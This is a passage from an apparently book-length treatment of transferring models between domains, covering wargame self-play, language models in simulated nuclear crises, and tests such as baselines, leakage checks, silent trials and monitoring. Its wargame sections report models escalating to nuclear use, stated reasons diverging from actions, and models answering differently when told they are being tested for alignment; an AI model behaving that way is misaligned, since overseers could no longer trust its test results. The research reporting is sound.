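| Unlimited replays | They provide enough games to learn from | Each costs only computing time | Each war happens once |

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, was a harder test. Players see only what their own units can see, damage is partly random, and by one count there are about 100 million possible actions at any moment. But the game still has fixed rules, a clear winner and software that can replay it endlessly. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), the study for the Ministry of Defence, estimates that one AlphaZero training run cost $250,000 or more, and that the StarCraft results cost several million dollars, including the development team.

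Goodman and colleagues compared wargames on 14 features with the games AI researchers commonly use, and found that StarCraft and similar games were the closest match. They looked mainly at wargames in which software determines the outcome of each order, so a simulator and replays already exist. The largest military exercises cover most of what happens in a war, including diplomacy, logistics and the aftermath of fighting, but they run mostly without computers and are therefore the hardest to learn through self-play.

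Even in the computer wargames that Goodman and colleagues examined, a player sees everything their units see, whereas a real commander depends on short reports from people under fire. The choice of scoring rules can also change how a program plays. Suppose a wargame awards 10 points for capturing a bridge and deducts 1 point for each vehicle lost. An attack with a 60 per cent chance of success and an average loss of five vehicles is worth 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 point, so the program attacks. If the designer deducts 2 points per vehicle, the same attack is worth −4 and the program stays where it is. Goodman and colleagues warn that badly chosen points can produce implausible behaviour and discourage a program from trying strategies its designers hadn't thought of.

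Programs have an advantage over human wargames because they can replay a scenario many times, while people usually have time for only a few runs. Suppose a defender has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a camouflaged tank column early, which would change the battle. A group that plays five times has a 23 per cent chance of seeing this happen, and if it does, it will make up at least a fifth of the group's results. If a program plays 1,000 times, it will happen about 50 times and have roughly the right weight in the results.

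### Data and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, distinguish prediction from judgment to explain which military tasks AI can take over. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what is worth achieving and what to give up for it. They expect automation to work where data are plentiful and people can specify the judgment in advance, as in logistics. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and the judgment is difficult.

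They also argue that an opponent will respond to good predictions by changing the problem, which a Go player cannot do. An army that faces accurate automated targeting, for example, has reason to stop fighting in formations that the software recognises, or to attack its enemy's alliances and public support instead.

One reply is that many military tasks are much narrower than "war". Shooting down an incoming rocket has a clear score, and engineers can use physics to simulate it well and repeat the test on a range. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept this for well-defined tasks with enough data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another. But even a narrow task meets these conditions only until an opponent changes it, for instance by sending cheap decoys until the defenders run out of interceptors.

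The part of the argument about data is weaker than it was in 2020, because language models have since been trained on a vast amount of writing, including accounts of past wars. The part about judgment still holds, because a more capable program doesn't settle what a government should be willing to sacrifice, and it gives the other side more reason to change the problem it is being used to solve.

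### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Self-play comes with a mathematical guarantee in *two-player zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(p, q) be a player's average payoff from strategy p when the opponent uses strategy q. Every finite game of this kind has a value v and an equilibrium strategy p\* such that

u(p\*, q) ≥ v for every q

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0 and p\* is to choose each option with probability 1/3. No opponent can make that strategy lose on average. If a game has several equilibrium strategies, each guarantees v, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds or whether the opponent learned a different one.

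The guarantee disappears when players gain by cooperating. In this game, two partners choose at the same time and each receives the amount shown:

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent plays Right | 0 | 1 |

Both players choosing Left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Right. An agent that learned Left in self-play always earns 1 with its own copies, the highest possible payoff, but earns 0 with a partner that learned Right. More self-play can't help, because the agent already plays perfectly with the only partner it has trained with. Tossing a coin would guarantee an average of 0.5 with any partner, half of what two people who share a convention would get.

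Wars and crises involve both competition and coordination. Two governments may want the same territory, but both want to avoid a nuclear exchange, and for that they need a shared understanding of what each other's actions mean. An AI adviser trained only against copies of itself might treat a naval blockade as an invitation to negotiate. If the other government sees the blockade as the first step of an attack, the adviser's good results in self-play would not prevent the misunderstanding.

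### Learning human conventions in Diplomacy

Researchers have met this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and one player's army can support another's. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presented DORA, an agent that learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of the game. In the full game, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with six human-like agents. This is close to a controlled test of the theory, because the learning method was the same in both versions and the theoretical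 guarantee applies only to the two-player one.

Starting from a strategy learned from human games helped, but further self-play still moved agents away from human conventions. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that either stopping the training early or choosing candidate moves with a fixed model of human play made agents more effective against human-like players.

Bakhtin and colleagues built on a method that makes it costly to depart from human play. Let τ be the *anchor*, a strategy that imitates human games. The agent maximises

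u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the agent's own strategy, u(π) is its expected payoff, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from the anchor. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, while a small λ lets it pursue the highest payoff.

Suppose that people in the Left-Right game choose Right 80 per cent of the time, and that two copies of an agent have learned to play Left. If Q(a) is the average payoff of action a against the current partner, the best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to

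τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

With λ = 1, the only stable outcome is for both copies to play Right about 90 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to move them from Left, which they play almost always. The stronger penalty makes the agents choose the convention that people already use, although two copies would score equally well with either one.

During planning, the researchers' agent, Diplodocus, draws λ at random from a range of values to represent players who differ in how closely they follow the anchor. It plays with a low λ itself, so it predicts that others will follow human conventions and searches for the best response to them. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one program and six anonymous humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on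 a standard skill rating.

This remedy requires records of how people in the target domain behave. The game Diplomacy has an archive of completed games, all played under the same rules. But governments have faced few nuclear crises, each under different circumstances, and a convention that held between Washington and Moscow in 1962 may not hold between another pair of governments now.

### Language models in command

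Language models seem to avoid this difficulty because they have learned many human conventions from human writing and can respond to a crisis described in words, without a simulator or a score. They can also propose moves that no designer listed. But their training did not reward them for handling crises well, and their decisions depend heavily on how researchers set up the exercise.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and notified only the side whose action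 it had changed.

No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, though losing models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most games, but only one deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so only once.

The models' success also depended on whether the scenario had a deadline. The table gives wins and losses against the other models, excluding the three games that models played against themselves.

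| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents learned to ignore its threats. It lost all four of these games. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and beat opponents that relied on its earlier restraint, winning six of eight games. If its six wins and six losses had fallen at random, all four games without a deadline would have been losses only about 3 per cent of the time. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but they belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

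Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible explanation is that every game ended with a winner, which gives a losing player less reason to settle than a crisis in which both sides can lose everything. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and the briefing described one as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play may have come from a model playing the role it was given.

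A different set-up produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games. It had more opportunities in those games, which lasted 16 turns on average, but a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 turns would lead to nuclear use in only about 28 per cent of games. The rest of the difference must come from how the studies posed the problem, including the opponents, the accidents and the need to win.

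### Comparisons with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, people who might advise a government. The experts, in 48 teams, played out a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and the models simulated such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates with no statistically significant difference from the experts' rates. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could have missed sizeable differences.

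The simulated teams also argued less than real ones, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. This was a serious failure, however closely the simulated teams matched real ones on average, because a wargame is supposed to show how different people would handle a crisis. The models tested are now old, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

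In newer tests, models agreed moderately with people at first, then less. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as American students who had taken part in four crisis exercises. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, which three of the exercises had, they did so 16 to 33 per cent of the time. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would match the students roughly 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The second-round figures are based on only 45 decisions, and another group of students might also have disagreed with the first.

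The models' explanations focused on stability and cooperation, but their actions became significantly more severe from one round to the next. Anyone who judged the models by their stated reasons would have missed this change. The students also escalated.

### Small changes to the question

Researchers often test whether a model answers consistently, since nobody has a record of correct answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once would not discover.

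Models also recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent), in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. Language may matter too. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found some models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

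A list of options can also hide what a model would otherwise propose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, but the original question allowed only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". Leaving out conditional cooperation made the models look more divided between cooperation and refusal than they were.

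Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers even more. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's average went down.

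The extra sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, the factor was civilian deaths for 12. The shift occurred mainly because the chance of success mattered less, and the weight of civilian deaths showed no clear overall increase. A model could therefore pass a safety test that states its purpose, yet weigh the same facts differently when a general asks. Chupilkin tested only this one, very direct sentence, and the result doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

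### The same game in different words

A crisis can differ from a wargame in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what changed a model's behaviour. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) removed most of these differences by using seven standard games from experimental economics, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to somebody else. They wrote 40 versions of each game, with different stories but the same choices and payoffs.

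If only the payoffs matter to a model, a rule that describes its choices in some versions of a game should also describe them in the others. The researchers fitted a simple rule to a model's choices in one set of versions, such as that it gives away a certain share of the money. They then applied the rule to a version they had left out and compared it with a rule fitted directly to that version. This resembles what economists call transfer error, but here a description of the model's behaviour is being transferred.

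They measured the gap with the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In this invented example, a model either shares or keeps the money, and each rule tries to predict which:

| Prediction and actual choice | Rule fitted to this version | Rule from other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share, model shared | 50% | 60% |
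| Predicted share, model kept | 10% | 30% |
| Predicted keep, model shared | 10% | 0% |
| Predicted keep, model kept | 30% | 10% |

The differences are 10, 20, 10 and 20 points, so the distance is 0.30. No measure scored from 0 to 1 can differ by more than this between the two rules. Accuracy differs by only 10 points (80 against 70 per cent), but the share of cases in which the rule predicts sharing differs by the full 30 (60 against 90 per cent).

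The average distance in the study was 0.349. It was only 0.052 for choices between lotteries and about 0.2 for two games of strategic reasoning, but between 0.46 and 0.53 for games about fairness, trust or contributing to a common fund. This is a problem for simulated diplomacy, which depends more on trust and reciprocity than on calculating odds.

These figures describe the worst case, so they can overstate the usual problem. In a separate check, adding the wording to a rule based on payoffs explained, on average, only another 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in the models' choices. The average distance also comes from four small or older models: GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of Llama 3.1. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, though it worsened the results in the ultimatum game, where a player can reject an unfair offer. DeepSeek-R1,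 a stronger reasoning model, had distances between 0.05 and 0.13. But the researchers tested it only on lotteries and the two strategic games, where the other models' behaviour had also transferred best, so its results don't cover trust.

### Results with no record to check them against

A weather forecaster can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but a wargame designer has no similar record to check against. Even a detailed history of a war shows only what happened after the choice a commander made, not what would have happened after the different choice that a model recommends.

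Researchers therefore use substitutes. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, excluding any that models seemed to recognise. It grades each recommendation on criteria such as choice of targets and timing. The models did worse in difficult terrain and when one side was much stronger. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses, but a plan that satisfies its grading scheme might still have failed in the field.

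The referee is another source of error. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI judges rule on 378 player actions from nine runs of an exercise about a security breach by AI agents, using the same dice rolls each time. Rerunning a judge changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could only adjust odds from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the odds freely. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. The players in this test followed a script. If they had reacted to events, one different ruling early on could have changed the rest of the game.

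The wargame format may encourage escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites John Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human cost of each decision. Lamparth and colleagues cite the same work by Emery when they describe an early American attempt to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more use of nuclear weapons. If Emery is right, some of the aggression in Payne's games could come from the format and might also appear with human players.

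For these reasons, the share of games that end in nuclear use can't be used to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war. Comparisons within one exercise are more reliable. Chupilkin changed one sentence and kept everything else the same, so that sentence must have caused the change in the answers, whether or not any of them was wise. A single game can also refute a general claim. Payne's results show that GPT-5.2 is not always cautious in a simulated crisis, but they don't show how it would behave as an adviser in a real one.

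A wargame can be valuable without modeling war accurately if it suggests something that people can check another way. If a simulated opponent wins by destroying the only bridge on a supply route, planners can check a map for another crossing.

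## Tests to pass before a model is moved

Most borrowed models take longer and cost more to test than a map, which planners can check in minutes. An organisation can save time and money by running the cheapest test first and stopping as soon as the model fails one. The table lists the tests in a workable order.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What should stop the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
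| Correspondence table | Parts of the model with no counterpart in the target domain | Assumptions nobody thought to list | The prediction depends on a part with no counterpart |
| Baselines | Complexity that adds nothing | Changes from one place or year to another | A simpler method or current practice does at least as well |
| Held-out domains | Reliance on the peculiarities of one domain | Problems in targets unlike the domains tested | Errors in some domains would cost too much |
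| Response check | Wrong reactions to a change in an input | Errors in the benchmark itself | The decision depends on a response that experts can't defend |
| Silent trial | Missing data and poor accuracy in live use | How people react to the predictions | The model does no better than current practice |
| Controlled field trial | Whether using the model improves results | Rare harms and slow changes | No worthwhile benefit, or harm to some group |
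| Monitoring | Decline after launch | Harm done before the outcomes arrive | Performance crosses a limit set in advance |

### The correspondence table

A *correspondence table* lists every entity, relation, operation, outcome and consequence of error that a model assumes. For each, it gives the counterpart in the target domain and the evidence that the two match. Suppose a council loses 40 of its 400 foster households each year and can afford extra support visits to 40 households. A mobile-phone company offers the council a model that predicts which customers will cancel their contracts.

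| | The phone model assumes | Counterpart in fostering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A customer | A household, often with two adults | The council's register |
| Relation | A customer can leave for a rival at any time | Carers can move to a private agency, but a child living with them makes leaving harder | Exit interviews |
| Operation | A discount makes leaving less likely | A support visit | None yet |
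| Outcome | The date the contract ends | The date carers resign, though some stop taking children without resigning | Placement records |
| Cost of a missed case | A year's bills | A child may have to move home | Placement records |
| Cost of a false alarm | A needless discount | A needless visit, and perhaps carers who feel under suspicion | Interviews with carers |

A model that predicts resignations would miss foster carers who stop taking children without resigning. The council can fix this by redefining the outcome as six months without a child by the carer's own choice. But nobody knows whether visits persuade carers to stay, and changing a definition won't settle that. The council can still test the forecasts, but it can't yet claim that acting on them would help.

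People from both fields need to fill in the table, because the company's analysts probably don't know that carers can stop without resigning, and the council's staff probably don't know that the model treats each customer's decision as independent. Carers in the same support group may leave together. An assumption that neither side thinks of won't appear in the table, so even a table with no gaps only justifies going on to the next test.

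### Four baselines

The council can use past records to compare the phone model with four baselines. Each method picks 40 households, and the council counts how many of them later stopped fostering.

| Method | Stopped, out of 40 picked |
|---|---|
| Average rate (every household gets the same 10 per cent, so the choice is random) | 4 |
| Lookup table using years of service and any recent placement breakdown | 11 |
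| Simple regression on five facts about each household | 13 |
| Current practice (the social workers' own list) | 12 |
| Phone model with its original settings | 9 |
| Phone model's design, refitted to fostering records | 16 |

The original phone model finds more than twice as many households as chance, but a lookup table based on two facts beats it. Only the refitted version is worth testing further. The comparison with current practice matters most to the decision, because the model would replace that practice. The regression matters because, if it had matched the refitted model, the council could have used a method its own staff can inspect and maintain.

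A lookup table can also show how much room there is for improvement. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains that it finds the best prediction for each combination of inputs. With enough cases of each combination, no other method using the same inputs can do much better. The economist Drew Fudenberg and co-authors use this limit to define a model's *completeness*:

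completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

*A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) reports errors for models that predict how often people choose one lottery over another. A standard economic model had an error of 0.0222, the best flexible model 0.0114, and a model that mixes twelve rules of thumb 0.0117. The rules therefore achieve 97 per cent of the flexible model's improvement over the standard model (0.0105 out of 0.0108). Seror uses a flexible model to estimate the lowest achievable error. Most organisations would have to do the same, because records from outside a laboratory rarely contain enough identical cases to estimate it with a lookup table.

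A model may predict well only because it can fit almost anything. Fudenberg and co-authors test for this by fitting the model to randomly generated patterns. It scores 0 if it can fit them all and 1 if it fits them no better than a very restrictive baseline. Liang reports that prospect theory, a leading account of how people misjudge risks, scored only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes. Its success at predicting such choices is therefore weak evidence that it describes them correctly.

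### Leakage

A comparison with baselines is worthless if leakage makes the complex model look better than it is. *Leakage* is a false link between inputs and outcome, created by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared their data. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

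They describe eight types, which fall into three groups. In the first, training and test data mix, for instance when researchers use the whole dataset to fill in missing values before they split it. In the second, an input reveals the outcome, as when a model for predicting high blood pressure includes whether the patient takes drugs for it. In the third, the test cases differ from those the claim is about, as when researchers claim a model works on new patients but test it on new images of the patients it was trained on. The council would have the second problem if its records included a field for "exit interview booked".

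Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil war, where several papers had reported that complex models such as random forests far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found 12 papers that tested predictions on separate data and shared their complete data and code. Four of these claimed that complex models were better, and only those four contained leakage. In three, the researchers had filled in missing values incorrectly, and in the fourth, some inputs were proxies for the outcome.

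With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random case where war broke out than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The regressions did this well even though their designers had built them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

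The re-analysis can't show how newer models would do on the same task. But leakage is a fault in the data and the test, so using a newer model doesn't remove it. In the civil-war papers, the complex models were also better at exploiting the leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a form with 21 questions for researchers to answer before they report a result, and answering them would have exposed all four errors.

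### Testing in other domains

An ordinary test sample comes from the same places and years as the training data, so it may reveal little about how a model will perform elsewhere. *Switching Contexts* (Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021) compared two programs for finding names in text, both trained on the same news stories. They scored 88.8 and 88.1 out of 100 on other stories from that collection, but 47.1 and 26.3 on Twitter posts. The news scores gave no indication that one program would do so much worse than the other on Twitter.

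*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines three measures for testing how well a model transfers. In an invented example, a model fitted in one town predicts household spending in another with an average error of £12. Refitting the same method to the second town's data reduces the average error to £6, and the best of all the methods researchers try has an average error of £5.

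| Measure | Definition | Example | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer error | Error in the target after fitting elsewhere | £12 | Whether the mistakes are affordable |
| Normalised transfer error | Transfer error divided by the lowest error of any compared method fitted to the target | 2.4 | Which method to use, when some targets are harder than others |
| Transfer deterioration | Transfer error divided by the same method's error when fitted to the target | 2.0 | Whether to collect target data and refit |

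Both ratios slightly overstate how badly a method transfers, because their denominators come from methods tested on the same data they were fitted to. Deterioration can also mislead on its own, because a method that is equally bad everywhere has a deterioration close to 1.

Andrews and colleagues applied the measures to 44 groups of people from 14 papers in experimental economics. The participants had stated the sure sum of money they valued as much as a given lottery. The researchers compared two economic models with two "black boxes", flexible methods with no economic theory built in. When the methods were fitted and tested on the same group, each black box beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. The researchers then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. The ranges in the table leave out the lowest and highest 5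 per cent of results.

| Method | Average error within a group (random forest = 1) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest (black box) | 1 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
| Kernel regression (black box) | about 1 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

The black boxes often transferred well, but when they failed badly, they did much worse than the other methods. These failures were mainly due to changes in the lotteries rather than in the people. Thirty of the groups, from 30 countries, had considered almost exactly the same lotteries, and among these groups the methods' transfer errors were indistinguishable.

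In the paper's example, the only training case is an even chance of $10 or nothing, which someone values at $3. A decision tree fitted to this case predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory uses the $3 to estimate how much the person dislikes risk, and it predicts just under $11 for a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of one in ten and $10 otherwise. The theory helps because it relates the value of one lottery to the value of another. It helps less when the relation between inputs and outcome changes, which was the more common problem in the census data that Liu and colleagues studied.

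Later work supports the main finding but narrows it. Liang wrote in 2025 that researchers still need to establish how broadly it applies. Seror's mixture of simple rules transferred well to an independent set of lottery choices. A flexible model had narrowly beaten it on the original data, but that model's performance fell sharply on the new choices.

*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (Aguiar, 2026) gives an example of a flexible model that transferred well. A thousand American adults had made choices about risk, delayed payments, losses, sharing money and other matters. Aguiar hid each person's choices in one area and had a Google model, already trained on artificial tables, predict them from the rest. Its error was 17 per cent lower than that of a forecast based on the median choice. The gain disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices between people,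 so the model was using connections between each person's decisions.

The model's settings stayed fixed, but it received 100 other people's answers to each question it had to predict, whereas the black boxes in the earlier study received no target outcomes. The areas also came from one survey of the same people, so this was a much smaller change of domain than going from phone contracts to fostering.

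### What nine tests can establish about a tenth

Suppose an organisation picks ten towns at random from a list, tests an unchanged model in nine of them and then uses it in the tenth. Because the towns were picked at random, each is equally likely to give the worst error, so the chance that the tenth does is one in ten, barring ties. Before using the model there, the organisation can therefore be 90 per cent confident that the error will be no worse than the worst of the nine.

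The guarantee is weaker if the tested domains must also supply the training data. With n domains in total, r of them used for fitting, Andrews and colleagues prove that

P(new error ≤ worst error observed) ≥ (n − r) / (n + 1)

With nine domains, one of them used for fitting, this gives 80 per cent. That may not be reassuring if the worst observed error is very large. In the lottery study, the random forest's worst error was 33 times the lowest achievable error.

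The guarantee also requires that the new domain be drawn in the same way as the others. Andrews and colleagues work out what happens if it comes from a different pool. Let Γ be the largest factor by which any kind of domain is more or less common in the new pool than in the old one. For an unchanged model, the guarantee becomes

n / (n + Γ²)

With nine tests, it is 90 per cent if the pools are the same (Γ = 1), 69 per cent if Γ is 2 and 50 per cent if Γ is 3.

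A pool of marketing campaigns contains no wars, so when a model is moved from marketing to war, Γ has no upper limit and the guarantee falls to zero. No number of marketing tests can offset that. Similarly, success at nine other phone companies is almost no evidence that a model will work in fostering, so the council should test the refitted model on records from other councils' fostering services.

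Even those councils may not be a fair sample, since the ones that agree to share records may be the best run. Andrews and colleagues cite American energy-saving experiments in which site selection was related to how well the programme worked. The organisation also has to decide what counts as a domain. Data from nine offices of one council can support a prediction about its tenth, but is a poor guide to another council.

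### Accurate predictions and wrong responses

A model can pass every test on held-out data and still fail when someone uses it to choose an action. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (Kasahara, Peters and Xu, 2026) compared ways of estimating how much fuel ships burn. The models fitted to data all predicted total fuel use in a held-out year to within a few per cent. An engineering formula from the UN's shipping agency did worse, with estimates 6.5 per cent too high for ships that carry dry bulk cargo such as grain.

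The researchers then used each model to predict what would happen if the ships changed speed. In the formula, the engine power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a ship that slows by 10 per cent needs 27 per cent less power. The voyage takes 11 per cent longer, but the main engine still burns about 19 per cent less fuel. The pure machine-learning models predicted almost no saving for bulk carriers. When their predictions were used in a cost-benefit calculation, slowing down lost money, although it was worthwhile under the formula.

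No data existed for the changed speeds, so Kasahara and colleagues used the formula as their benchmark, but the formula could also be wrong. When they estimated its coefficients from the data instead of fixing them, the response to speed was weaker, and they couldn't tell whether this came from how ships report fuel or from real physics. The check shows that models with similar accuracy can support opposite decisions, but not which decision is right.

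They also tried an automatic warning based on how far each case lies from the training data. It flagged at least 90 per cent of cases when they moved a flexible model from one type of ship to the other, but only 5 to 6 per cent when they changed speeds by up to 10 per cent. That is hardly more than the 5 per cent it flags in ordinary data, even though the flexible models barely responded to the change in speed. A large distance is therefore a reason for caution, but a small one doesn't show that a model is safe to use.

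The council could run a response check without any physics, by asking experienced staff whether the model's implied effect of extra visits is plausible. Social workers probably make more visits to households with more problems, so carers who receive many visits may be more likely to leave. A model fitted to records of visits and departures could forecast departures accurately and still imply that extra visits drive carers away. If staff find that absurd, the council should not use the model to decide how many visits to make.

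### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model makes live predictions that nobody acts on, as in the Kent test of crime forecasts. Most of the advice on running one comes from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model beforehand. Researchers then check how complete the data are, how well the predictions match outcomes in each group of patients, and how often the model has no basis for a prediction about a patient. Testing on past records can miss these problems because someone may have corrected or completed the records later.

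The council would hide the refitted model's list of 40 households from the social workers, ask them for their own list, and a year later compare both lists with what had happened. If the model's list included 16 of the households that stopped and the social workers' list included 12, the difference could easily be luck, so the trial would need several councils or several years.

Hospitals have no common standard for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that this stage has received less attention than building models or formal clinical studies. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says the review found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure. An organisation that commissions a silent trial should therefore choose the baseline, the measure and the passing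 score before the trial starts.

Who runs the tests also matters. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 products on the market that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence. The other 29 were covered by 131 studies, of which only 38 per cent were independent of the manufacturer.

### Controlled field trials

Accurate forecasts don't help if staff ignore them or respond badly. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, lists harms that a silent trial can't reveal, including alert fatigue (staff stop noticing frequent warnings) and automation bias (they trust the computer too readily). Finding these harms requires a trial in which some people use the model and others don't, preferably assigned at random.

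The trial should compare the model with current practice. Comparing visits to households on the model's list with no visits at all might show that visits help, but not that the council needs the model. If a visit keeps half of the carers who would otherwise have stopped, then in a council of 400 households, visits guided by the social workers' list would prevent 6 of the 40 departures, and visits guided by the model would prevent 8. The council would lose 34 households with the social workers' list and 32 with the model's. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 47,000 households in each group, or nearly 240 councils in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

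A less demanding plan has two parts. The silent trial shows which list contains more of the households that are about to stop. Then, in a small trial, a random half of the households on the model's list receive visits. If visits cut the share that stop from 40 to 20 per cent, about 80 households in each half would be enough to detect the difference, and four councils could supply them in a year. The plan assumes that visits work equally well for households on either list, which would be false if the model mostly finds carers who have already decided to stop.

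Medical researchers have shown that randomised trials of AI are practical. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 of them, and 81 per cent reported positive results on their main measure. That share may overstate how often new tools will succeed, because developers are more likely to run and publish trials of models they expect to do well. Such trials are still uncommon, and *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective clinical trials support fewer than 10 per cent of the AI medical devices that American regulators have approved.

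### Monitoring and a rule for withdrawal

Once the council acts on the forecasts, the model will look wrong whenever extra support keeps a flagged household from stopping. To keep measuring the model's accuracy, four councils could each choose ten of their 40 flagged households at random and give them only the ordinary support. If the model still works as it did in the trial, about 16 of the 40 households chosen across the four councils should stop within a year.

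The councils might agree to withdraw the model if nine or fewer stop. If the model is still working, chance alone would trigger this rule about 2 per cent of the time. If the true rate has fallen to 20 per cent, well below what the social workers achieve, the rule would detect the fall in the first year about 73 per cent of the time. With a higher limit, the councils would detect more failures but also withdraw more good models. They need to set the limit before launch, because people who have paid for a model can usually find a reason to keep it for another year.

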